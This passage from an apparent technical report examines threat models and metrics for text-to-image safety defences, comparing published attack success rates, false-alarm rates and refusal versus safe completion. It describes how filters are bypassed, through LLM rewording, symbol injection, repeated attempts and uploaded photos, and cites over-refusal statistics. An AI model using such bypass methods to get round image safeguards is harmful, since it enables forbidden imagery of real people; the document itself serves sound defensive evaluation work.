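Here $\text{Emb}_s$ is the original embedding, $\text{Emb}_t$ is the part that one network identifies as harmful, and $S$ contains a score between 0 and 1 for each token. The provider chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value removes more of the harmful content but also more of the prompt's legitimate meaning. Qiu and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ for users with many violations. An account's twentieth attempt would then face a stronger defence than its first, and a new account would presumably start at the lower setting. A budget for such a service therefore needs to specify both attempts per account and accounts per adversary. A test with $\alpha$ fixed at its starting value measures the defence only against users with a clean record.

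### Input channels

Testing only text prompts is reasonable for a system that accepts nothing else, but many services also let users upload pictures, edit earlier results and continue a conversation. Each of these channels can carry part of a request. A short editing instruction may be harmless with one photograph and forbidden with another, so a filter that reads only the text cannot tell the two requests apart. In a conversation, several acceptable changes might add up to an image that the service would have refused if asked for it at the start.

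The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images makes it especially important to test image uploads. An adversary who wants such a picture of a private individual will often have to upload a photograph, since the model is unlikely to know what that person looks like. A text-only test would miss the most obvious way to make images that the operator has to forbid.

Research on several input channels at once is less settled. NIST says that, until recently, most work on attacks and defences dealt with a single type of data. Some papers found that models combining text and images are more resistant to attack, while others showed that attackers can target all the inputs together. NIST lists testing such models as an open challenge. A developer who can test only text should say so in the threat model and limit any claim of robustness to text prompts.

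### Reading the system without altering it

Qi and colleagues give the adversary the strongest setting for two of the five choices, access to the weights and knowledge of the defences. This combination makes sense only if the adversary can read the deployment but not alter it, because an adversary who could alter it could delete SafeGuider.

Putting the defence inside the model only partly solves this problem. SafeGen changes Stable Diffusion's weights, so there is no separate filter to delete, but the original weights are still available and an adversary could use those instead.

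The threat model by Zhang and colleagues explicitly bans tampering with the parameters, the defence and the software environment. In NIST's terms, protecting the first two roughly corresponds to denying the adversary model control and source code control. Protecting the software environment excludes ordinary hacking of the platform, which NIST leaves to conventional cybersecurity. NIST also observes that attackers with read-only access to a model may still mount stronger attacks than those who cannot inspect it.

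Even with this condition added, SafeGuider assumes an unlikely adversary. Anyone with the service's model weights and the hardware to run them can make forbidden images at home, and so has little reason to attack the service. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the adversary's own model is worse than the one under attack. SafeGuider's assumption makes more sense as a worst case for testing. A defence that withstands an adversary with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, as long as the less informed adversary does not get more attempts, better feedback or extra input channels.

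This reasoning holds only if the tester uses the knowledge. Prompts written before a defence existed cannot exploit its particular weaknesses, even if the threat model gives the adversary full knowledge. Testing against an adversary who uses that knowledge requires an adaptive test.

### Four published threat models

The table below compares the SafeGuider statement with those for SafeGen, Embedding Sanitizer and the defence by Zhang and colleagues. All four papers describe an adversary and a governor or service provider, but they omit different details.

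| | SafeGen (Li and colleagues) | Embedding Sanitizer (Qiu and colleagues) | SafeGuider (Qi and colleagues) | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's access to the weights | Not stated | None for the target; full access to a local substitute | Can read parameters and architecture | Cannot modify them; reading not mentioned |
| Knowledge of the defences | Not stated | Not stated | Full | Not stated |
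| Feedback | Can query and interact with the model; no details | Can interact with the model; no details | Not stated | Sees the generated outputs |
| Number of attempts | No limit given | Various prompt variants; no limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Input channels | Text, including captions made from explicit images | Text | Text | Text |
| Tampering with the defence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the service is closed | Not mentioned | Not possible |
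| Governor's access to the model | Full access to the parameters | Full access to the parameters | No direct access to the parameters | Access to the inference pipeline |

SafeGuider is the only one of the four that gives the adversary more access to the image model than the governor has. Limiting the governor's access makes the defence easier to add to somebody else's model, but the governor then cannot repair a weakness in the model itself. SafeGen and Embedding Sanitizer instead give the governor full access to the parameters.

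These gaps make results hard to compare across the papers. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both let the adversary gather prompts from automated attacks, but neither team specifies whether those attacks can take the new defence into account. A low attack success rate could then mean either that the defence is strong or that the adversary did not know about it. None of the four statements sets a budget, so a defence tested with one attempt per prompt and another tested with a hundred could both satisfy the same threat model.

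## Stating the robustness goal as a measurable requirement

In SafeGuider's threat model, the governor's goal is to prevent unsafe content "across various out-of-distribution" attacks. This goal can't be tested as written because it doesn't specify a rate, a number of attempts or a list of attacks. To make it testable, a developer first has to decide what counts as one successful attack.

### The conditions for success

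Jin and colleagues define success as several conditions that must all hold. The adversary starts with a forbidden request $p$ and turns it into an adversarial prompt $p'$, from which the model makes an image $x$. The attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the text filter $T$, the image passes the image filter $F$, the judge $J$ finds the image harmful, and the alignment check $A$ confirms that it matches the original request:

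$$s = \mathbf{1}[T(p')=1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[F(x)=1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[J(x)=1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[A(p,x)=1]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $s$ is zero if any condition fails. The success rate is the average of $s$ over all the adversarial prompts.

Their benchmark results for DACA, an attack that uses a language model to reword forbidden requests, show how much the later conditions matter. Of 400 DACA prompts sent to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 228 passed both filters, a bypass rate of 57%. Only 33 of those produced an image that the judge found harmful, an attack success rate of 8.25%, and people confirmed 32 (8.00%). The judge rated the images from the other 195 prompts harmless. It may have missed some harmful ones, but rewording a request often seems to remove what made it forbidden. A developer who reported only the bypass rate would overstate the number of forbidden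 images about sevenfold.

The 8.25% doesn't account for whether the images match the original request, which Jin and colleagues report separately. For DACA, 30% of the generated images matched. The two figures can't be combined, because the matching images may or may not be the harmful ones, so the rate for all four conditions could be anywhere from 0 to 8.25%. A governor can reasonably ignore the match, because if someone asks for a violent scene and receives a pornographic one, the operator has still delivered a forbidden image. The match matters more to a researcher who wants to know how well an attack works.

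### Why published rates disagree

DACA's measured success rate varies widely between papers. In *PIXJAIL*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eleven published attacks and ran each one in its original setting and under a shared protocol. The original DACA paper reported 30% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the rebuilt version reached 28.3% in the same setting. Under the shared protocol, the rebuilt version reached 95.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Jin and colleagues measured 8.25%.

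The filters cannot explain all of that gap. They blocked 43% of the prompts in Jin and colleagues' test, so even if every blocked prompt would otherwise have worked, the success rate would have been only 51.25%. The rest must come from differences in the requests, the rebuilt attack, the judge or the image settings. Sheng and colleagues count an attack as successful when the image triggers no safety filter and a judge finds that it fulfils the original request. Their formula has no separate condition for a text filter.

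The papers mostly measured different things. Three of the eleven headline figures are bypass rates, seven are success rates with one attempt per prompt, and one allows four attempts. Defence papers add further variants. *Patronus* (2025), for example, generates images with five random seeds per prompt and has four people judge them. Careless experiments are probably not the main cause of the differences. In the original settings, the mean absolute difference between the rebuilt attacks' rates and the published rates was 3.8 percentage points, with a maximum of 16.1 for an attack whose code was unavailable.

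*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different quantities.

### The two measures in SafeGuider's tables

The main results for SafeGuider mix two measures in one column, because Qi and colleagues count filter bypasses for external defences and unsafe images for internal ones. On the sexual prompts from I2P, OpenAI's moderation service has a filter bypass rate of 91.00%, while the concept-suppression method ESD has an unsafe image rate of 32.44%.

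These figures do not show that ESD prevents more unsafe images, because the first one does not measure what the model drew. If only 33 in every 228 prompts that passed the moderation service gave a harmful image, as with DACA, the attack success rate against the service would be about 13%. The true share could be much higher, and it can't be worked out from the table.

A filter's bypass rate can be safely compared with another safeguard's attack success rate only when the bypass rate is the lower of the two. If the filter blocks every prompt it flags, its own attack success rate can't exceed its bypass rate. The text filter GuardT2I let through 11.01% of the prompts in P4D, a symbol-injection set, so at most 11.01% of them could have produced an unsafe image. SafeGen's attack success rate on the same set was 70.00%, which is worse unless errors by the judge explain the difference.

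SafeGuider's own row has no such ceiling. Its recogniser flags unsafe prompts, but a second step then edits them and generates an image anyway, and that image may still be unsafe. The full rate is

$$\text{ASR} = b\,u_{\text{missed}} + (1-b)\,u_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $b$ is the share of adversarial prompts that the recogniser misses, and the two $u$ terms are the shares of missed and flagged prompts that end in an unsafe image. The main tables give only $b$, which is 0.46% for P4D. Elsewhere Qi and colleagues report that the complete system removed 82.57% of the nudity on this set, leaving about 17%. That figure measures an amount of nudity and not a share of prompts, so it does not reveal $u_{\text{flagged}}$. But if just 10% of the flagged prompts still gave an unsafe image, the attack success rate would be about 10%, more than twenty times the figure in the table.

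A requirement for any system with safe completion should therefore count every image that reaches the user, whichever route it took.

### How many prompts a claim needs

A test uses a sample of prompts, so its result would vary somewhat if the tester drew another sample. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For $k$ successes in $n$ prompts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

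$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for DACA's 33 successes in 400 prompts runs from 5.9% to 11.4%. The difference between the judge's count of 33 and the human annotators' count of 32 is trivial compared with the width of that interval.

A result of zero successes also needs an interval. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. No success in 300 trials supports a rate below about 1%, and a claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

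SafeGuider's lowest reported rates are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Its 0.46% on P4D corresponds to one prompt in 218, a set size that also fits the rates for most of the text filters, and the interval for one in 218 extends to 2.6%. On the sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell, another symbol-injection set, the reported rate is 0.01%. The text filters' rates there fit a set of 243 prompts, in which one success would be 0.41%, so the 0.01% presumably means no successes. Zero successes in 243 prompts can only support a rate below about 1.2%. These are still strong results for a recogniser.

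The trials also have to be independent. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so thirty prompts with ten images each provide less evidence than 300 separate prompts. The tester should count each prompt, or better, each underlying forbidden request, as one trial.

An interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not errors by the judge or differences between the test requests and those that real adversaries make. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want a threat model to specify a distribution of attack goals. Jin and colleagues took 50 prompts from each prohibited category, so their 8.25% is an average that weights every category equally. An operator whose adversaries mostly want one kind of image could face a very different rate.

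### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A test of 300 prompts with no successful attacks cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, so an adversary who makes 100 attempts could still succeed more often than not.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. In *SPOT* (2026), each prompt has its own distribution of possible images, and so its own chance of producing an unsafe one. The table shows three hypothetical sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1% on one attempt.

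| Set of requests | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One request in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When requests differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the share that eventually succeed but understates the danger from the easiest requests. An adversary who finds the request in the last row that always works can make forbidden images without limit.

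Published results show both effects. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten images for each I2P prompt on FLUX.1 Dev without a defence. Their judges flagged 24.74% of the images. If the ten attempts were independent, 94% of the prompts would give at least one unsafe image at that rate, but only 53.97% did. Evidently some prompts produce unsafe images repeatedly and many never do, which fits the finding that over a third of I2P is harmless or irrelevant. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) shows the other effect. It took adversarial prompts that had worked with one random seed and tried each with ten new seeds. On average, more than seven of the ten still gave an unsafe image, and nearly all did against the two strongest settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. The average rate for the whole set is irrelevant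 once an adversary has such a prompt.

A defence can improve one of these measures while worsening the other. When Xue and colleagues adapted SAeUron, a concept-suppression method, to FLUX.1 Dev, the share of unsafe images fell from 24.74% to 21.02%, but the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image in ten rose from 53.97% to 57.31%. The defence may have made the worst prompts produce unsafe images less often while leaving more of the other prompts with a small chance of producing one. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they increased the randomness of a language model's answers. Over most settings, the average success rate stayed near 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

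Counting the best of several attempts also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless image by mistake. Q16, one of the two judges that Xue and colleagues used, wrongly flagged 6.4% of harmless images in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. If those errors were independent, a prompt that never produced an unsafe image would still have a 48% chance of counting as a success after ten attempts. The per-prompt figures above probably include many of these false successes, which could partly explain a small change such as SAeUron's. People should check the image behind each success before counting it in a per-request rate.

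A single number therefore cannot describe resistance to a persistent adversary. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend plotting the share of requests with at least one success against the number of attempts. In their tests on language models, an automated judge found no successful answers when Llama 2 was given 50 harmful requests once each, but found at least one for half of the requests when each was repeated 100 times in the same words. Giving two attacks different numbers of attempts reversed their ranking, although the second test also changed how one of them searched.

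The same experiment suggests a useful baseline, which is to submit the original forbidden requests unmodified, as many times as the attack is allowed to try. If repetition works nearly as well as the adversarial prompts, the weakness is the number of attempts allowed, and limiting requests may help more than improving the filter.

Some image-generation papers already report a worst case as well as an average. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of unsafe images at one image per prompt and the highest unsafety score expected in a random batch of 25. Each batch mixes images from different prompts, so that score reflects what someone might see while browsing, but it is weak evidence of whether an adversary who keeps working on one request would succeed.

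### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A success rate applies only to the kind of attack used to measure it, so the requirement must also specify how far the test attacks may differ from those used to train the safeguard. "Out-of-distribution" can mean new prompts from a training dataset, new datasets made with an attack family used in training, or an attack family absent from training.

Qi and colleagues trained SafeGuider's recogniser on about four-fifths of a collection of 9,275 harmless prompts, 8,585 vocabulary-substitution prompts from a dataset called META and 2,000 symbol-injection prompts from one called MMA. They kept the rest for testing and call those prompts "in-domain". Their out-of-domain attacks come from four other datasets but belong to the same two families, vocabulary substitution (I2P and SneakyPrompt) and symbol injection (Ring-A-Bell and P4D). This is a harder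 and more useful test than new prompts from META and MMA alone, but it gives no evidence about how the recogniser handles a new family of attacks.

A recogniser may have difficulty with a new family of attacks. Qi and colleagues measured the distance between groups of prompts in the embeddings that the recogniser uses, with a score that is 0 for identical groups. Vocabulary substitution scored 0.496 against harmless prompts and 1.000 against symbol injection. It is thus closer to harmless prompts than to the other kind of attack, and a recogniser trained on only one kind might well miss the other. A developer could check this by training a recogniser without symbol-injection prompts and then testing it on them, but Qi and colleagues report no such test.

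*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, for two attacks on language models, the best single configuration failed on prompts that succeeded under other settings of the same attack. A dataset made with one configuration may therefore underestimate what even a familiar attack family can do.

Some papers use the term for a new type of harm instead. Xue and colleagues trained their defence on six I2P categories and treated sexual content as the new domain. The defence adapted to a small amount of data from that domain before the test, so the result shows how quickly it can learn about a new harm, not how it handles one it has never seen.

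A confidence interval can only support a claim about named attack families, because no sample can represent attacks that nobody has invented. A requirement for one family might be that the system returns an unsafe image for no more than five of 600 forbidden requests drawn from the content policy, with up to 20 submissions each. Five successes in 600 put the upper end of the interval at 1.9%, which supports a claim that fewer than 2% of such requests succeed within 20 submissions. A sixth success would raise the upper end to 2.2%. The developer should apply the limit to each family separately. If the 600 requests mixed families and all five successes came from the 300 that used vocabulary substitution, the pooled result would pass, although the interval for that family would reach 3.8%.

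## Stating the practicality goal: false alarms, image quality and safe completion

A service that refused every request would meet any limit on attack success, so a threat model also needs requirements that protect ordinary users. Qi and colleagues set a practicality goal of image quality for harmless prompts and safe completion for unsafe ones. This goal has to be expressed in numbers before it can be tested, and safe completion can conflict with robustness.

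### Image quality on harmless prompts

Qi and colleagues use three measures. The generation success rate is the share of prompts that return an image, which for a filter is 100% minus the false positive rate. The CLIP score compares the prompt with the picture by using the CLIP model to turn both into vectors, and a higher score means a closer match. LPIPS compares the picture with a reference image by using the internal features of a neural network, and a lower score means a closer match.

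They tested two sets of harmless captions. One came from Conceptual Captions, which also supplied the recogniser's harmless training prompts, and the other came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Safeguard | Images returned, Conceptual Captions | Images returned, COCO | CLIP score, COCO | LPIPS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 28.41 | 0.708 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 99.00% | 99.00% | 28.06 | 0.712 |
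| NSFW Text Classifier | 70.60% | 64.87% | 26.19 | 0.777 |
| GuardT2I | 27.17% | 52.34% | 24.69 | 0.794 |
| SafeGuider | 100% | 100% | 28.41 | 0.708 |

GuardT2I let through only 27% and 52% of the two sets, so its low bypass rates on adversarial prompts are partly due to overblocking. SafeGuider scores 100% by design, because it generates an image even when its recogniser flags the prompt. Concept suppression also scores 100% because it always generates an image, even if the image is badly distorted.

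The false positive rate of SafeGuider's recogniser is more informative. It flagged 0.70% of the Conceptual Captions set and 0.15% of the COCO set. The COCO result is three prompts in 2,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.44%. Qi and colleagues list the Conceptual Captions set as 9,000 prompts, but they held out only a fifth of the captions for testing, which would be about 1,850. The test therefore probably included captions the recogniser was trained on.

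SafeGuider's CLIP and LPIPS scores on COCO were almost certain to match those of the undefended model. SafeGuider passes unflagged prompts to the image model unchanged, so at most three images in 2,000 could differ because of the safeguard. The quality of those three images would be more informative, but Qi and colleagues do not report quality separately for harmless prompts that the recogniser flagged.

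Each score also has its own weaknesses. On Conceptual Captions, GuardT2I refused nearly three-quarters of the prompts, but the CLIP score fell only from 27.52 to 21.55. The average includes the black images that replace refused pictures, which evidently still receive a substantial score. CLIP scores also vary between test set-ups, so they are useful mainly for comparison with an undefended model in the same test. For undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, Qi and colleagues report 28.41, *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.56, and *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) reports 24.65.

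LPIPS is harder still to interpret. The undefended model scores 0.708, so the reference images are not its own output but presumably the photographs that came with the captions. A good picture can fit a caption without resembling a particular photograph. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues report 0.701 for the same model and captions, and this difference of 0.007 is larger than the 0.005 gap between the undefended model and ESD in their main results. A more sensitive test would generate each image twice from the same random seed, with and without the safeguard, and compare the two pictures.

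### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. NSFW Text Classifier wrongly flagged 29% and 35% of the captions above. A classifier that appears to be the same one flagged 15% of 10,000 harmless prompts that Jin and colleagues took from real users of an image generator.

Everyday captions also contain few of the words that set off a filter. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings in the video game Minecraft. They tested five systems on a sample of these prompts and on harmful versions of the same prompts. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or if most of three AI judges found the image harmless.

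| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Safety Checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between how often models refuse harmless prompts and how often they handle harmful ones safely, and describe the trade-off as fundamental. Their averages suggest some room to improve on both, though. DALL-E 3's developer interface refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and handled more of the harmful ones safely. In ChatGPT, DALL-E 3 refused harmless prompts almost three times as often as it did through the developer interface, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively attribute to stricter filter settings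 for the general public.

Some refusals seem to have depended more on a prompt's wording than on its harm. In the illegal-activities category, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1 Pro also refused more of the harmless prompts (72.5%) than the harmful ones (58.4%).

These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, and all five systems are now old. Some refusals may also have been correct, since a harmless prompt can produce a harmful image that a filter should withhold. The judges found harmful content in 10.8% of the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 made from the harmless prompts. A developer should test both ordinary prompts and risky-sounding ones, and report the two false positive rates separately.

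### False alarms at a realistic base rate

Even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because most users don't ask for anything forbidden. In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, a text filter using GPT-4o-mini, with a few example judgements in its instructions, detected 76.56% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 6.68% of the harmless ones. Another text filter, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, detected 43.83% and wrongly flagged 0.14%.

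Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1% are unsafe. That gives 10,000 unsafe prompts and 990,000 harmless ones.

| | GPT-4o-mini with examples | Omni-Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts flagged | 7,656 | 4,383 |
| Unsafe prompts missed | 2,344 | 5,617 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 66,132 | 1,386 |
| Share of flagged prompts that are unsafe | 10% | 76% |

If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are unsafe, the last row is

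$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

In the benchmark, 37% of the prompts are unsafe, and 87% of the prompts that GPT-4o-mini flagged were unsafe. At a base rate of 1%, with the same error rates, nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. The lower base rate also reverses the ranking by accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter classifies correctly. GPT-4o-mini leads Omni-Moderation by 87% to 79% in the benchmark, but trails it by 93.2% to 99.3% at the 1% base rate. A filter that never flagged anything would score 99.0%, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a filter.

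A better basis is the number of extra false alarms per additional detection. In the example, GPT-4o-mini catches 3,273 more unsafe prompts than Omni-Moderation and flags 64,746 more harmless ones, a ratio of about 20 to one. If 10% of the prompts were unsafe, rather than the 1% assumed here, the ratio would fall to about two to one. Operators therefore need to estimate the base rate in their own traffic.

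For a general service with an image filter behind the text filter, 20 false alarms per detection is probably too many, because a missed prompt may still produce a harmless picture and the image filter may stop a forbidden one. Omni-Moderation would suit such a service better, although at 4 billion prompts a week even its false positive rate would mean more than 5 million false alarms a week. The operator of a children's service might accept GPT-4o-mini's rate, as might an operator worried about a category where a single failure is very serious, such as intimate images of real people. GPT-4o-mini could also be a first stage that sends the 7.4% of prompts it flags to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them.

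The choice also depends on what the policy forbids. Omni-Moderation detected 70% of the sexual prompts but only 12% of those about illegal activities, while GPT-4o-mini detected 84% and 74% respectively. An operator concerned mainly with nudity would therefore lose much less detection by choosing Omni-Moderation than the loss across all categories. A larger model is not necessarily a better filter. GPT-4o without examples detected 91% of the unsafe prompts but flagged 55% of the harmless ones.

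### The time a safeguard adds

Slow responses also make a service less practical. Qi and colleagues measured an average of 64.98 seconds per image without SafeGuider and 76.85 seconds with it, an increase of 18%. The second average includes both requests that only went through the recogniser and requests whose prompts were then edited. The recogniser adds only 0.04 seconds according to their table of results, although their text implies about 4 seconds for the same configuration. When they ran the editing step on every request, the average rose to 87.60 seconds.

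If editing takes about 22.6 seconds and the recogniser almost none, an average increase of 11.87 seconds means about half the test prompts were edited. On a service where the recogniser flagged 1% of prompts, the average increase would be about 0.3 seconds. Users whose prompts were flagged would still wait more than 20 seconds longer, enough for an adversary to notice the safeguard had acted.

Percentage increases in generation time do not carry over between test set-ups. Jing and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds per image for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6.25 seconds with SafeGuider, almost eleven times as long. The added 5.67 seconds was about half the added time that Qi and colleagues found, but their undefended baseline was more than a hundred times slower. A developer should therefore report the added seconds on named hardware, separately for flagged and unflagged prompts.

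Other safeguards vary widely in speed. In tests by Jin and colleagues, NSFW Text Classifier took 18 milliseconds per prompt and the language model Llama-Guard-3 took 1.4 seconds. Llava Guard, which inspects finished images, took 12.6 seconds. The system by Zhao and colleagues, which uses a language model to rewrite unsafe prompts, added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt on average.

### Why nudity removal is not a success rate

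SafeGuider's recogniser misses 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P. The full system, which edits flagged prompts instead of refusing them, reduces the nudity that NudeNet detects by 83.33% relative to the undefended model. Like the removal rate on P4D, this figure measures the reduction in nudity, not the share of images that are safe.

Qi and colleagues do not give a formula for the removal rate, but their description fits

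$$\text{removal rate} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{defended}}}{N_{\text{undefended}}}$$

where $N$ is the amount of nudity that NudeNet finds across all the images, probably counted as exposed body parts. The rate can be negative, which a share of images cannot. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored −23.93% on the sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell, meaning that NudeNet found more nudity with the defence than without it.

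Suppose 100 prompts produce images with 300 exposed body parts on the undefended model and 50 with the safeguard. The removal rate is 83.3%. The remaining 50 body parts might be spread over 50 images or concentrated in 10, so the attack success rate could be 50% or 10%.

Models with similar shares of safe images can differ widely in how much nudity they remove. On I2P's sexual prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that 91.3% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were safe, although the model removed only 65.4% of the nudity relative to version 1.4. ESD had a similar share of safe images, 90.7%, but removed 88.6% of the nudity. A developer who compared only the shares of safe images would miss this difference.

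### What safe completion costs in robustness

Jing and colleagues tested SafeGuider end to end by judging the images it returned. On sexual prompts from I2P, 11.44% of the images were unsafe, compared with 72.64% for the undefended model. SafeGuider's average over four categories was 8.33%. The percentages are consistent with 201 prompts per category, which would give the 11.44% a confidence interval of 7.7% to 16.6%.

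If the recogniser also missed 5.48% of these prompts, and every missed prompt produced an unsafe image, the misses would account for less than half of the 11.44%. The rest would have come from prompts that the recogniser caught and the system then edited, so refusing flagged prompts would have cut the share of unsafe images by at least half. The comparison is rough, because Jing and colleagues used a different selection of prompts and a different judge, and were testing SafeGuider as a competitor to their own method. It is still better evidence of what users would receive than the recogniser's miss rate or the amount of nudity removed.

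The drawback is even clearer in a defence that intervenes after generation. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) used NudeNet to flag unsafe images, then searched for extra words to add to the prompt that would produce a safe one. The search generates 180 quick candidate images for each flagged prompt. Averaged over several models, defences and attacks, it reduced the attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%, so more than half of the flagged prompts still produced an image that NudeNet classified as unsafe. Withholding every flagged image would have reduced the measured rate to zero. That result would prove little, because NudeNet was used both to filter images and to measure attack success, but the system would not have returned images it had good reason to think were unsafe.

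### When to refuse and when to complete

Refusal puts a firm limit on what a flagged prompt can produce. It is also quick, and the user knows what happened and can rephrase the request or complain. With safe completion, if the governor misclassifies a harmless request, the user may get a picture of something else with no explanation.

*OVERT* suggests that rewriting a prompt often changes its meaning. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44.0% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For prompts about sexual content, 66.2% did. The rewriting was meant to preserve the meaning of prompts that needed no correction, so a governor that also has to remove something may do worse.

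The argument for safe completion is strongest where false alarms are frequent or users mean no harm, because a slightly altered picture is better for the user than none. Zhao and colleagues also point out that image models handle prohibition badly. A request for a sign forbidding some activity can produce a picture of that activity. Rewriting the prompt can give the user the intended sign, which a refusal cannot do. When they rewrote every prompt in one test, including harmless ones, the CLIP score fell only from 26.17 to 25.84. But rewriting often changed the meaning of prompts in *OVERT*, so the small drop may be more because the CLIP score misses such changes than because the images matched the original prompts.

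Safe completion is worth its risks only if the images are useful, and removal rates don't measure usefulness. A system that returned a blank canvas for every unsafe prompt would remove 100% of the nudity. Qi and colleagues give examples to support their claim that the images are meaningful, but they don't score how well each image preserves the harmless part of the request. Comparing the image with the original prompt using CLIP would be misleading, because it could penalise the system for leaving out the forbidden part. Instead, people can list the harmless elements of each request beforehand and check which of them appear in the image.

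An operator can choose different responses for different categories of content. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports the results of adversarial prompts for two models. With the larger model, 77.0% of the prompts produced safe images, 21.9% were blocked and 1.09% produced unsafe images that reached the user. For sexual content, the shares were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%, while 87.7% of hate prompts produced safe images. The card does not report how many of the safe images resulted from deliberate redirection, but the service clearly blocks a far larger share of prompts in some categories than in others.

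The card gives no false positive rate for harmless prompts, so a reader cannot tell how often this level of safety blocks ordinary users' requests by mistake. For an earlier image generator, OpenAI (2025) tracked both whether the system produced images that broke the policy and whether it refused too much. Reporting both is especially important for a safeguard with adjustable thresholds. Qi and colleagues suggest that providers who put user experience first could lower SafeGuider's safety requirement, but every robustness figure would then need measuring again at the new setting.

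A reasonable policy is to refuse prompts in categories where one forbidden image would be very serious, and elsewhere to offer safe completion, check the finished picture and refuse if it fails. The practicality requirement can limit how often the governor refuses or alters each kind of harmless prompt. For instance, it might allow no more than three refusals or alterations in 2,000 ordinary prompts drawn from the service's own traffic. Three would support a claim that the true rate is below 0.5%, while a fourth would raise the upper end of the confidence interval to 0.51%. Harmless prompts that sound risky need a separate and probably looser limit. Altered images should count against both limits unless people confirm that they still show what the user requested.

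## Choosing where the governor acts

A governor can act on the prompt's text, its embedding, the model's weights, the image during generation, or the finished image. Acting early saves computing time, but acting later gives better evidence because the governor can examine something closer to what the user will receive.

| Where the governor acts | What it can examine | What it can change | Access it needs |
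|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The user's words | Can refuse or rewrite the request | The request, before the model receives it |
| Prompt embedding | The text encoder's vectors | Can refuse, or alter the prompt or its embedding | A text encoder and control over what the image model receives |
| Weights | Nothing about the individual request | What the model is able to draw | All the parameters it edits |
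| Denoising steps | Internal signals or the unfinished picture | Can stop, steer or repair the image | The running model's internals |
| Finished image | The picture | Can withhold or replace it | The output, before the user receives it |

### Prompt text

The simplest arrangement needs no access to the model. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model compares each request with the content policy, and the service refuses the request or passes it on. A company that builds on another company's closed image model could do the same.

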